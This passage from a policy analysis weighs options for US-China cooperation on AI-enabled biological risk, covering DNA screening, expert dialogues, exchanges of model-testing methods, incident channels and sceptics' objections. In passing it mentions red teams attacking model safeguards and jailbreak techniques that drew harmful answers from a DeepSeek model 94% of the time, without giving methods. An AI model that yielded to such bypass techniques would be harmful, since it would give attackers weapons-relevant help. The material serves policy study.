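The share of the world's production that is already screened is also uncertain. ChinaTalk puts it at roughly 80% of global capacity. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* traces that number to the consortium's 2017 estimate of its own members' share, which is too old to show how large the gap is today.

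Some of the gap might close without diplomacy. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American conditions for market access could spread screening worldwide through commercial pressure. A Chinese company that wanted to sell to American universities would then have a reason to meet American standards, whatever Bessent and He Lifeng agreed, but a company that sold only in China would not. A bilateral deal would not reach every weak point either, because many providers in poorer countries have no explicit duty to screen (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

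Screening is a good argument for cooperation on biology but a weaker one for joint risk assessment. Washington and Beijing could both require it even if one thought an attack ten times as likely as the other did. They would only have to agree on which sequences are dangerous enough to flag. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology will maintain the American list. Comparing it with a Chinese list would be a small joint assessment of hazards, although the two sides would have to avoid showing attackers which sequences get through.

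### Other agreements among experts

Besides the work of NTI and CACDA, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and the West since 2023. Their founders include the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement participants signed.

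The scientists asked states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They expected significant damage from cyberattacks within a year, but saw the biological danger developing "on a slower timeline". A government that wanted to begin with the most urgent threat could therefore use their statement to argue for starting with hacking. Those who favour starting with biology can reply that talks should begin before the danger arrives, as the scientists also recommend.

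The London participants proposed removing the most dangerous biological material from the data before training open-weight models. Users can undo many of the safeguards developers add after training more easily than they can teach the model the material that was left out. The scientists warned that filtering alone is not a lasting solution, though it may slow the spread of dangerous abilities while developers find stronger protections.

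A second set of proposals came from INHR, a civil-society organisation active in Geneva. Its working group consulted experts at several events in 2025, including a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. BWC delegates received INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which contains twenty proposals. Its endorsers include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and, in China, Concordia AI, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

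Several of the proposals would be useful to the AI dialogue. INHR wants each government to name one agency as its official technical contact on AI and biology, and to share threat information regularly to support counter-terrorism. American police who uncovered a plot would then know whom to tell in Beijing. INHR also asks governments to consider when they should restrict access to a model's trained parameters. Chinese organisations endorsed this request, which commits nobody to a restriction, even though many Chinese developers release open-weight models.

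Goldsmith would go further on intelligence. He wants American agencies to watch online forums for people adapting open-weight models to cause harm, and to remain willing to exchange what they learn with China. He also wants common standards for screening the production of dangerous agents. Allies would agree on these first, and the United States would then seek Chinese cooperation. The intelligence exchange would be harder because it might expose sources.

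These proposals overlap most on safeguards, with the London scientists, INHR, and NTI and CACDA all supporting DNA screening. They agree less clearly on who should assess the risk. The London scientists want the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for biological uplift. INHR wants governments to oversee or carry out tests at home and to share good practice. Only NTI and CACDA call explicitly for joint efforts to assess biological risks. The texts therefore offer more support for parallel assessment than for a single report.

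They are also not fully independent. Concordia AI, which endorsed INHR's proposals, joined NTI in 2026 to launch a working group of evaluators from China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. People from Tianjin University, whose biosafety centre endorsed the same proposals, also reviewed WHO's laboratory guidance. Several agreements can come from much the same small group of specialists. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) also limits the working group's members to discussing information that is already lawfully public.

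### What former officials think is feasible

Kimmel tested whether people who had negotiated with China shared the specialists' optimism, and published the results in ChinaTalk in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. Seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden rated twelve possible topics for the AI talks, as did six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. Each person gave every topic two scores from 1 to 5, one for the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress on it and one for its value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

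Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials put only two topics above 50%, and neither was biology. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement, and the other was using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

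Biology did much better when Kimmel combined feasibility with value. Four topics then led the list:

- the risk that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel concludes that the governments should start with the first three, in a working group that would share information that is easy to share and later move on to closer technical cooperation. But a topic can rank near the top of the combined scores because it is important, even if experienced negotiators doubt that talks on it will succeed. The combined scores favour biology if "the best place to start" means the subject most worth the effort, but the former officials' scores favour nuclear risk and software security if it means the subject most likely to produce an early result.

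The sample is too small to settle the matter. If the group scores are averages, one former official changing a rating from 2 to 4 would raise the group's score by almost 0.3 points, enough to move a topic across a threshold or past the topics ranked next to it. Kimmel also recruited the officials from his own professional contacts, and the Track II participants from his contacts and their referrals, so other former officials might be more or less hopeful.

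The gap between the two groups deserves a little more weight than the exact ranking because it appeared on nearly every topic. But it is weaker evidence than the same result in twelve separate studies, because a few people who are pessimistic about China in general would give most topics low scores. The poll shows that some experienced American negotiators doubt that official talks on biology would make much progress. It can't show how common that doubt is, and it included no former Chinese officials.

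### Whether governments follow the experts

The case for beginning with biology depends partly on the inference that if Chinese and American experts can agree, their governments probably can too. The record so far gives this inference little support. By September 2026, Concordia AI had counted twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, but the US and Chinese governments had not held a second official session in the two years after the first, in Geneva. Nine months after NTI and CACDA published their statement, no published text from the official talks had adopted its call to assess biological risks.

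One official text comes close to the experts' concern about biological risk. According to a Chinese account of the September summit, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Misuse could include a terrorist using a model to plan a biological attack, but it could also mean fraud, hacking or propaganda. The text also doesn't commit either country to measuring anything.

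The new American screening policy partly carries out the fourth point of the NTI-CACDA statement, but Washington appears to have acted for domestic reasons. Trump ordered a replacement for the old framework in May 2025, nine months before the two organisations published their text. Hopkins credits the momentum behind screening in the United States to support from both parties, demand from industry and biosecurity incidents.

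Experts may also agree more readily than officials, because people who join a Track II dialogue usually think that talking is worthwhile and do not have to defend a budget, protect intelligence or answer to a legislature. Officials also have to consider what an agreement would reveal and how a rival might use it. The organisers of a Track II dialogue can choose a subject on which agreement is likely.

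*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials value AI safety talks because they could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to share less. American voters are unlikely to be the main obstacle to talks. In a YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with ReThink Media, nearly 80% of registered voters said that working with China on catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism served US national security.

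Mistrust about state weapons could also spread into talks about terrorists. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day Xi's visit to Washington began, Nathan Paxton argues that rivalry over AI may change how each government reads the other's intentions. Leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival, and suspicion in one field carries over into another. If American politicians talk about denying China the most powerful AI, Beijing may worry more that the United States would use it to develop biological weapons, even if Washington has no such plan. The same test of a model can show both what a terrorist might learn from it and what a state laboratory could do with it, so officials cannot keep the two subjects as separate as NTI and CACDA did on paper.

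Expert agreement is better evidence of what a deal could contain than of whether the governments will reach one. It shows that some informed people in both countries can accept wording on DNA screening, non-state actors and technical contact points, which negotiators could borrow if they wanted an early result. Kimmel suggests that the governments ask companies, scientists and AI safety organisations for public comments and engage more closely with the Track II talks. If officials from both sides invited the NTI and CACDA experts to brief them on the second point of their statement, that would be stronger evidence of official interest than another unofficial declaration.

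## The view that the two sides should exchange methods rather than assess jointly

Several American researchers want the AI dialogue to have a more modest goal than a joint risk assessment. They think each government should test its own models and reduce its own risks because that serves its own security. The two would share their methods, but neither would make its safety measures depend on the other's. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Unlike a parallel assessment, this approach lets the two sides work on different risks and doesn't require either to produce an estimate.

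### Acting in parallel

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that technical experts from government agencies should meet regularly to share information, plans and research, rather than to negotiate. The experts would start with three risks: AI help with cyberattacks; AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and AI errors that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. They would compare how they test models for these risks before release and how they reduce the risks. Each side might also promise to contact the other if something urgent happened between meetings.

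Exchanging methods is less than some former officials and analysts want. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, hopes for safety agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Triolo wants the governments to define red lines on several subjects, including biosecurity and the use of AI by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come after repeated exchanges have restored a minimum of trust.

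Proponents of exchanging methods take as their model the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In their reading, each government had its own reasons for the policy, and neither's restraint depended on the other's. They think officials negotiated only when and where to announce it.

The precedent fits biology less well. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons probably required little of either government, whereas testing every advanced model for biological misuse would take companies time and money. But Biden and Xi didn't have to agree on how likely a machine was to launch a nuclear weapon. In a similar statement on biology, each country might promise to test its most capable models for help with biological weapons before release. As with DNA screening, the two governments could make that promise without agreeing on the size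 of the risk.

Sheehan expects such an exchange to make models in both countries safer and to show each government what the other is doing about safety. Without that knowledge, he argues, leaders will assume that their rival is racing ahead with no safeguards. He thinks participants in a long discussion can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which is useful to know even though it guarantees nothing. He doesn't ask American officials to take Chinese assurances on trust.

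### What to share and what to withhold

In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries protect their secrets by discussing how to look for dangers but keeping the details of what they find to themselves. The countries would first agree on a small set of severe risks that clearly threaten both, then compare ways to organise red teams, the groups that attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses.

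In biology, Knight and Singer suggest discussing how to run laboratory uplift studies safely. American and Chinese experts could compare laboratory security rules and ways to choose harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. They would withhold the techniques they use to draw dangerous answers out of a model. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would also have them withhold any specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into their models.

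Methods are hard to separate from content. An expert who explains why one harmless task is a good substitute for a dangerous one may reveal which step of the dangerous work is hardest. Sheehan accepts that learning to test for an ability can come close to learning to build it. He would still share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. The figures are illustrative, and he doesn't explain how officials would measure safety or capability. If technical exchanges looked too risky, he would have the two sides discuss testing in general terms.

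RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting instead. RAND, like Knight and Singer, cites the Cold War, when American experts shared information with the Soviet Union about preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. That precedent supports helping a rival with safety, but it doesn't settle how much to tell them about testing AI.

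Knight and Singer would also have the two sides compare safeguards that work from outside a model, such as filters on its answers, and exclude any that require access to its inner workings. This protects companies' secrets but does little about open-weight models, which users can run without the developer's filters. The London scientists proposed filtering the training data, but that is part of how developers build a model, which Knight and Singer want to keep private. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical talks on making open models more secure, as long as Washington doesn't use the talks to press China to stop releasing them.

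All these writers would exclude bargaining over export controls from the talks. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Sheehan argues that safety work needs sustained effort, which a government is unlikely to make if it sees the work only as a concession.

### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

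Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a standing body that could organise such exchanges. It would have four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's rules.
3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of an AI incident.
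4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group led by representatives whom each government appoints. Subgroups would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover both military and non-military matters. They borrow the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They would introduce the body in phases, and it would make sense to agree on shared definitions early.

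Washington and Beijing have since agreed in principle to notify each other of incidents. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh explain how a channel for these notifications might work without either side demanding concessions for taking part. If both governments fear the same accidents, neither has a reason to withhold participation as leverage. Elmgren and Koh see signs of this shared fear in China's 2025 emergency response plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They want a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, because political crises may disrupt military channels more easily.

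Their channel would cover only some biological cases. They define an incident as an event in which an AI system's failure, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A terrorist attack using a pathogen made with AI help would qualify. A plot that police had already stopped might not, and even if it did, the channel would not carry intelligence about the plotters. Officials would have to discuss that plot in the routine exchanges or elsewhere.

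The review after an incident is the part of the plan closest to joint risk assessment. If terrorists had used an AI model to prepare an attack, American and Chinese experts would have to examine how much the model had helped. The experts could compare their answers with evidence from a real case, though they could learn little from one case about how often such attacks might happen.

### Who should be in the room

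MacCarthy and Schonander write that the 2024 Geneva talks failed because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Knight and Singer give the same account. Singer adds that the Chinese officials wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

Official records support only part of this. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) confirms that China also sent specialised agencies, such as its internet regulator. But the Foreign Ministry led the delegation and these agencies played a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In the newsletter's view, Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the overall US-China relationship. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety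 Dialogue?* reports that some Americans privately complained about the number of Chinese diplomats and generalists.

The claim that Washington sent technical experts is weaker. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Geneva channel as the work of generalists and says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" there. The two officials who led the American side held technology posts, but in diplomacy and national security. According to the White House statement, American officials also raised a political complaint of their own, about China's misuse of AI. The two governments probably did want different conversations, but both sides lacked people who test models.

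MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington to match the seniority of China's delegation and also send technical experts. Asia Society explains that one agency can't fill both roles because, in each country, the people who know how to test advanced models are often not the officials with authority.

On the American side, Asia Society considers the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) indispensable. CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, but companies submit their models voluntarily and it can't block a release. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. Asia Society thinks the agency's experience would be hard to leave out if the talks turned to weapons of mass destruction. It adds that this might be the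 easiest early subject for a technical exchange, because neither country wants such abilities to spread.

China has no agency with a clear mandate to assess the most serious risks from advanced models. Its closest counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes. The network doesn't test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Asia Society recommends China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* as a reference for technical talks because it covers biological misuse and grades risks by severity.

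These suggestions would bring more expertise in testing than in biology to the talks. The nuclear agency's tests did not cover pathogens, and none of these bodies is a health agency. CAISI may also find it hard to explain its methods to Chinese officials, because the administration reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluation reports.

### What Chinese scholars propose

Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, also begins with the nuclear statement in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), but he wants to build more on it. He would invite other nuclear powers to adopt it and have experts break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps to find specific risks. Outside the military field, he suggests that the two countries work on frameworks for classifying and assessing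 AI risks that many other countries could accept. The shared risks he lists include AI-related biosecurity and help for terrorist organisations. He hopes this work would lead the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

His colleague Xiao Qian is more definite about where to start. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) names cyberattacks and biological misuse as logical first subjects. Her detailed suggestions on misuse mostly concern hacking, deepfakes and fraud, and she does not say what the two sides would do about biology. She also proposes emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and a joint technical working group, which could compare testing methods and ways of classifying risk.

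Xiao blames both governments for the slow start. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks but keeps adding sanctions and export controls, while Beijing asks for technical talks without publishing a clear agenda. She advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The American proposals would keep export controls off the agenda but leave Washington free to tighten them at any time, including just before a meeting. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, likewise doubted that the two countries could fully separate AI talks from the rest of their relationship.

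Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the exchange to be reciprocal. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes her warning that China would not accept risk-assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Her condition is compatible with Sheehan's approach if both sides share information and each decides for itself how to use it. But Knight and Singer think China still lacks much of the technical capacity to measure catastrophic risks. American officials might therefore expect to teach, while Chinese officials expect to be treated as equals.

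The two sides also disagree about access to models. Some Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system properly without access to it, and Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily read this as pressure to hand over American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep model access off the agenda. An exchange of methods avoids the dispute because each country can test its own models.

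### The proposals on the ladder of cooperation

Most of these proposals belong on the second rung, the exchange of methods. The incident channel does not have its own rung because a government can warn of an event without estimating a risk.

| Proposal | Place on the ladder | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Rung 2, on protocols only | Little or no technical cooperation |
| Sheehan | Rung 2 | No bargaining; binding agreements only as a bonus |
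| Knight and Singer | Rungs 1 and 2 | Details of findings stay private |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Rung 2, or rung 3 if both sides evaluate the same risk | No negotiated commitments |
| Godek and Elmgren | Rungs 1 and 2, with a possible joint review of a past incident | Narrow scope |
| Sun | Rungs 1 and 2, possibly rung 3 | Frameworks must suit other countries too |
| Xiao | Rung 2, through a joint working group | Needs a calmer political climate |
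| Cai | Rung 2 | Exchange must be reciprocal |

Xiao went a little further in May and suggested that the two countries run scenario exercises on AI risks, jointly or in parallel. For an exercise about a biological attack, both sides would have to agree on the attacker, target and AI system, which is also the first step of a risk assessment.

### Whether an exchange that binds nobody can change anything

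The main objection to parallel action is that either side can listen and then do nothing. A June 2024 article in China-US Focus argued that even parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough.

Its supporters reply that neither government is likely to accept more than an exchange of methods at present. Trump told Fox News in May that it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing, and Cai's warning suggests that Beijing would resist rules written in Washington. The September summit produced only an incident channel and a promise to exchange views. This makes the reply plausible, but neither government is known to have rejected an offer from the other of a binding agreement on biological risk.

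There is some evidence that countries improve safety without a binding deal. In July 2025, while the official talks were suspended, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for severe risks, including biological ones. Knight and Singer also cite the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. China punished him and later brought many of its rules closer to those in Europe and North America, at least on paper. But it did so after a scandal and strong foreign criticism, so the case is weak evidence of what a quiet exchange between experts would achieve.

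An exchange of methods is most likely to help a developer that wants to make a model safer but doesn't know how. It will help less if the developer knows how but fears that the extra work would delay a release. Knight and Singer report that standard techniques for getting around safeguards drew harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Better methods might close that gap if it comes from inexperience, but not if the company has other priorities.

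Parallel action has a particular weakness with open-weight models, because attackers in either country can choose the least protected model. Each government can act alone, but its protection still depends partly on what the other does. A regular exchange might at least show either government that the other country's developers were not testing for biological misuse, which would give that government a reason to strengthen other defences, such as DNA screening.

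## The view that the talks will achieve little

An exchange of methods helps only if both governments enter it to reduce risk. Sceptics in Washington suspect that Beijing wants American technology and time to catch up, while those in Beijing suspect that Washington wants to slow China down. Most of these sceptics expect the AI dialogue to produce little, and some fear that their own government will give up too much for it, but few oppose talking altogether.

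### The case in Washington

The former diplomat Jay Kimmel sets out the hawks' reasoning, although he rejects their conclusion. As he explains it, long negotiations stall changes to the status quo, which is almost certainly what China wants in some fields. Attending the talks also lets Beijing look responsible while it delays binding rules. He thinks Washington may have similar reasons to talk and do nothing.

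Trump's trip to Shenzhen in November 2026 offers some support for this view. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, American media reported that he had put off tougher limits on chip sales, and he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". But in the same week the Commerce Department tightened other chip controls, with a rule that took effect on the day he met Xi. Trump was also protecting the whole summit, where trade mattered far more than AI.

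Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, has made the most detailed argument for this view. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the United States "cannot just wish good faith cooperation from China into existence". Before the Beijing summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind in AI and that it believed it could catch up. As long as it believes this, he argues, it will worry more about falling further behind than about a terrorist with a dangerous model. He therefore expects China to use the talks to seek technology and to refuse any limit that would slow it down. If China did accept a limit, he adds, the United States could not verify compliance.

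McGuire connects this to China's view of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and claimed that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear testing in 1963, only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened leaders in both countries. Chinese leaders have had no such experience. McGuire adds that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control promises, but gives no examples.

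The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, worries that a country that keeps an AI agreement could be left at a disadvantage if the other does not. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, while the others had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it in secret. In R Street's view, an AI agreement would be open to both kinds of cheating, because inspectors have nothing like tonnage to measure. The comparison is a good argument against a treaty that caps AI development. It is a weaker argument against a joint risk assessment, which caps nothing, unless the two governments also promise to act when a model crosses an agreed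 threshold.

Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would judge the Chinese government by what it does after each summit. In *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), he writes that American officials should be sceptical of "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails". He cites the promises of May 2026. By early September, China's soybean purchases had only recently picked up, and a sale of Boeing aircraft was reportedly collapsing. In November, American officials were still complaining about farm purchases. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that China had been buying more, but wanted lower tariffs on its consumer goods before it committed to further purchases.

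Slow soybean purchases are weak evidence about AI safety talks, because either side in a trade deal can delay its part to put pressure on the other. But a broken promise on AI testing could go unnoticed for much longer than one on soybeans. Anyone with customs data can check whether China has bought the soybeans, while few outsiders could tell whether a Chinese laboratory had tested a model as thoroughly as its government claimed.

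### The case in Beijing

A week before the September summit, Wu Xinbo, head of Fudan University's institute of international studies, told a defence forum in Beijing that the United States might be proposing AI talks as another way to delay China's progress. China "must be very careful", he said, according to *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展*, a report on the Taiwanese news site udn. But Wu also wanted the two countries to discuss the risks and consider a set of rules, since by his estimate they have 90% of the world's AI capability between them. A column in Jewish World Review reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, had also warned that safety talks could turn into containment.

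The suspicion grew in September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on American companies to slow development of the most powerful models. He wanted the United States to discuss safety with China, but also to widen its lead by cutting off China's access to advanced chips. Global Times called the idea a "Cold War script" aimed at China, according to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, an article in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that Amodei's measures could have legitimate security reasons, but would become competition policy if officials judged them by whether they slowed China's progress.

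In *“中国AI威胁论”*, a commentary on the state-run site China.com.cn, Xie Hui (2026) accuses Western critics of pursuing technological exclusion in the name of safety. Xie, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, asks whether they judge a risk by how people use a technology or by who owns it. Xie writes that commentators call research on humanoid robots innovation when the American military does it and a threat when China does.

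Terrorist use of AI in biology easily passes Xie's test, because the danger comes from what the attacker does with the model, regardless of where it was developed. The remedies may not pass as easily. About 70% of the altered models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. If a joint assessment found that open-weight models added most of the biological risk, Chinese officials might see it as a judgment against their own industry, even if the estimate was sound.

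Other commentators object to limits because China is the weaker party. In October, the Global Times opinion article *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* warned that the language of arms control could "package unilateral constraints" and write America's present lead into international rules. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted before the September summit that the talks would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". According to Asia Times, Chen also wrote that Washington would not give way on access to technology and wanted rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. Chen, a provincial columnist, does not speak for the government, and Beijing has continued to support the talks. But Chen's prediction about their results has held up fairly well so far.

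The two cases reinforce each other. McGuire recommends both a safety dialogue and "maximum pressure" on China's access to chips. He sees these as separate policies with one purpose, but a reader in Beijing could take the combination as proof that the safety talks are part of the pressure.

### What "controllable" means

The two governments can agree on wording and still disagree about what it requires. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI. Kimmel warns that such phrases can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. An American official might therefore take "controllable" to mean that a developer can shut a model down, while a Chinese official might also want a model that no foreign supplier can cut off.

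Translation makes joint risk assessment harder, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Xie uses it both for the safety of AI and for national security. The term *shengwu anquan*, in the title of China's Biosecurity Law, can likewise mean biosecurity or biosafety. American and Chinese officials who agreed to assess "biosecurity risks from AI" could therefore understand the task differently, with one side considering only terrorists and the other also considering laboratory accidents.

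The US and Chinese governments have already agreed on a broader phrase that they interpret differently. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington meant manageable competition that produces trade deals, while Beijing also meant respect for its "core interests", which include Taiwan. The two leaders agreed in November to draw up an action plan for this relationship, apparently without having settled what the relationship is.

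Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University fears the same outcome for military AI. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. His worry seems justified, because Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions as covering both "any" decision and "major" ones.

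Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of a Track II dialogue on AI since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms, according to the Tsinghua centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). The reports do not yet amount to a shared glossary, but they would show officials where the two sides differ.

The difficulty is greatest in summit statements, where vague wording helps both leaders claim success. It should be smaller in a technical assessment, because the two sides can define their terms by experiment. Once they agree to measure "uplift" with a named laboratory exercise, slogans about control cannot change the result, though the two sides could still disagree about whether the exercise was the right one.

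### Whether risk channels fail when the two sides need them

Kimmel offers negotiators three warnings from earlier US-China arrangements. They illustrate several ways the AI dialogue and the incident channel could fail, although they cannot show how often such arrangements fail because he chose them as warnings.

During Xi's state visit to the United States in 2015, the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel calls the accord short-lived and unenforceable. A breach was hard to prove under its wording, because a government caught copying a company's files could claim that it wanted them for national security, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Kimmel gives no figures for theft before and after the accord, so he doesn't show how much effect it had.

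This was a promise to give up something useful, so it is a poor guide to how a channel for warnings would work. It is more relevant to a joint risk assessment, where one team might leave out an alarming test result. The other team would then have to judge whether the omission was deliberate without seeing the files that could settle the question.

Contacts between the United States and China shrank after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, as well as talks on climate change. The climate talks are the most worrying precedent for biology. Climate change threatens both countries, yet China suspended the talks to punish the United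 States for a visit that had nothing to do with them.

The AI dialogue might survive a similar crisis because Bessent and He Lifeng run it alongside the trade talks, whereas none of the dialogues on Kimmel's list was economic. Beijing would therefore have more to lose by walking out, although it could suspend the AI sessions alone and keep the trade talks going. A test could come soon if the White House releases an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, which Harding says it was still holding back in September.

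When a Chinese spy balloon caused a crisis in 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for such crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way after a politically sensitive incident. This is the best evidence against the incident channel, because the equipment existed and one side chose not to use it. But some of the military talks that China had suspended over Taiwan were still frozen at the time, so the suspension and the unanswered call were partly the same breakdown in communication.

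A government is least likely to respond when another demands an explanation, since answering can look like an admission of guilt. A warning should be easier to receive. Chinese officials would have good reason to read a tip about terrorists in China, but much less reason to reply if Washington asked whether a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, discusses this risk on the Trivium China Podcast. The episode's summary suggests that Beijing would withhold information after a major AI incident, as it did over COVID-19.

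### The maritime agreement that came back

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement has a better record. The two militaries signed it in 1998 to make encounters between their ships and aircraft safer. Meetings stopped in August 2022 along with the other military dialogues, resumed in April 2024 and have been held twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest ran in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, overlapping with Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen.

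The nature of the work probably explains much of why the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement has survived. American and Chinese ships and aircraft keep meeting regardless of politics, so the officers always have new cases to discuss, and they have a written standard to judge them by. The talks also don't require either side to give up ships. In Shanghai the officers reviewed a year of practice under a memorandum on safe behaviour in air and sea encounters, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The American side included people from the Pacific Fleet, the Air Force and the Coast Guard, and the US Indo-Pacific Command described the sessions as talks between operators.

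Political support mattered too. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), the Chinese navy said the Shanghai meetings were meant to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. The meetings may therefore depend on good relations between the leaders, and could stop again if those relations worsen.

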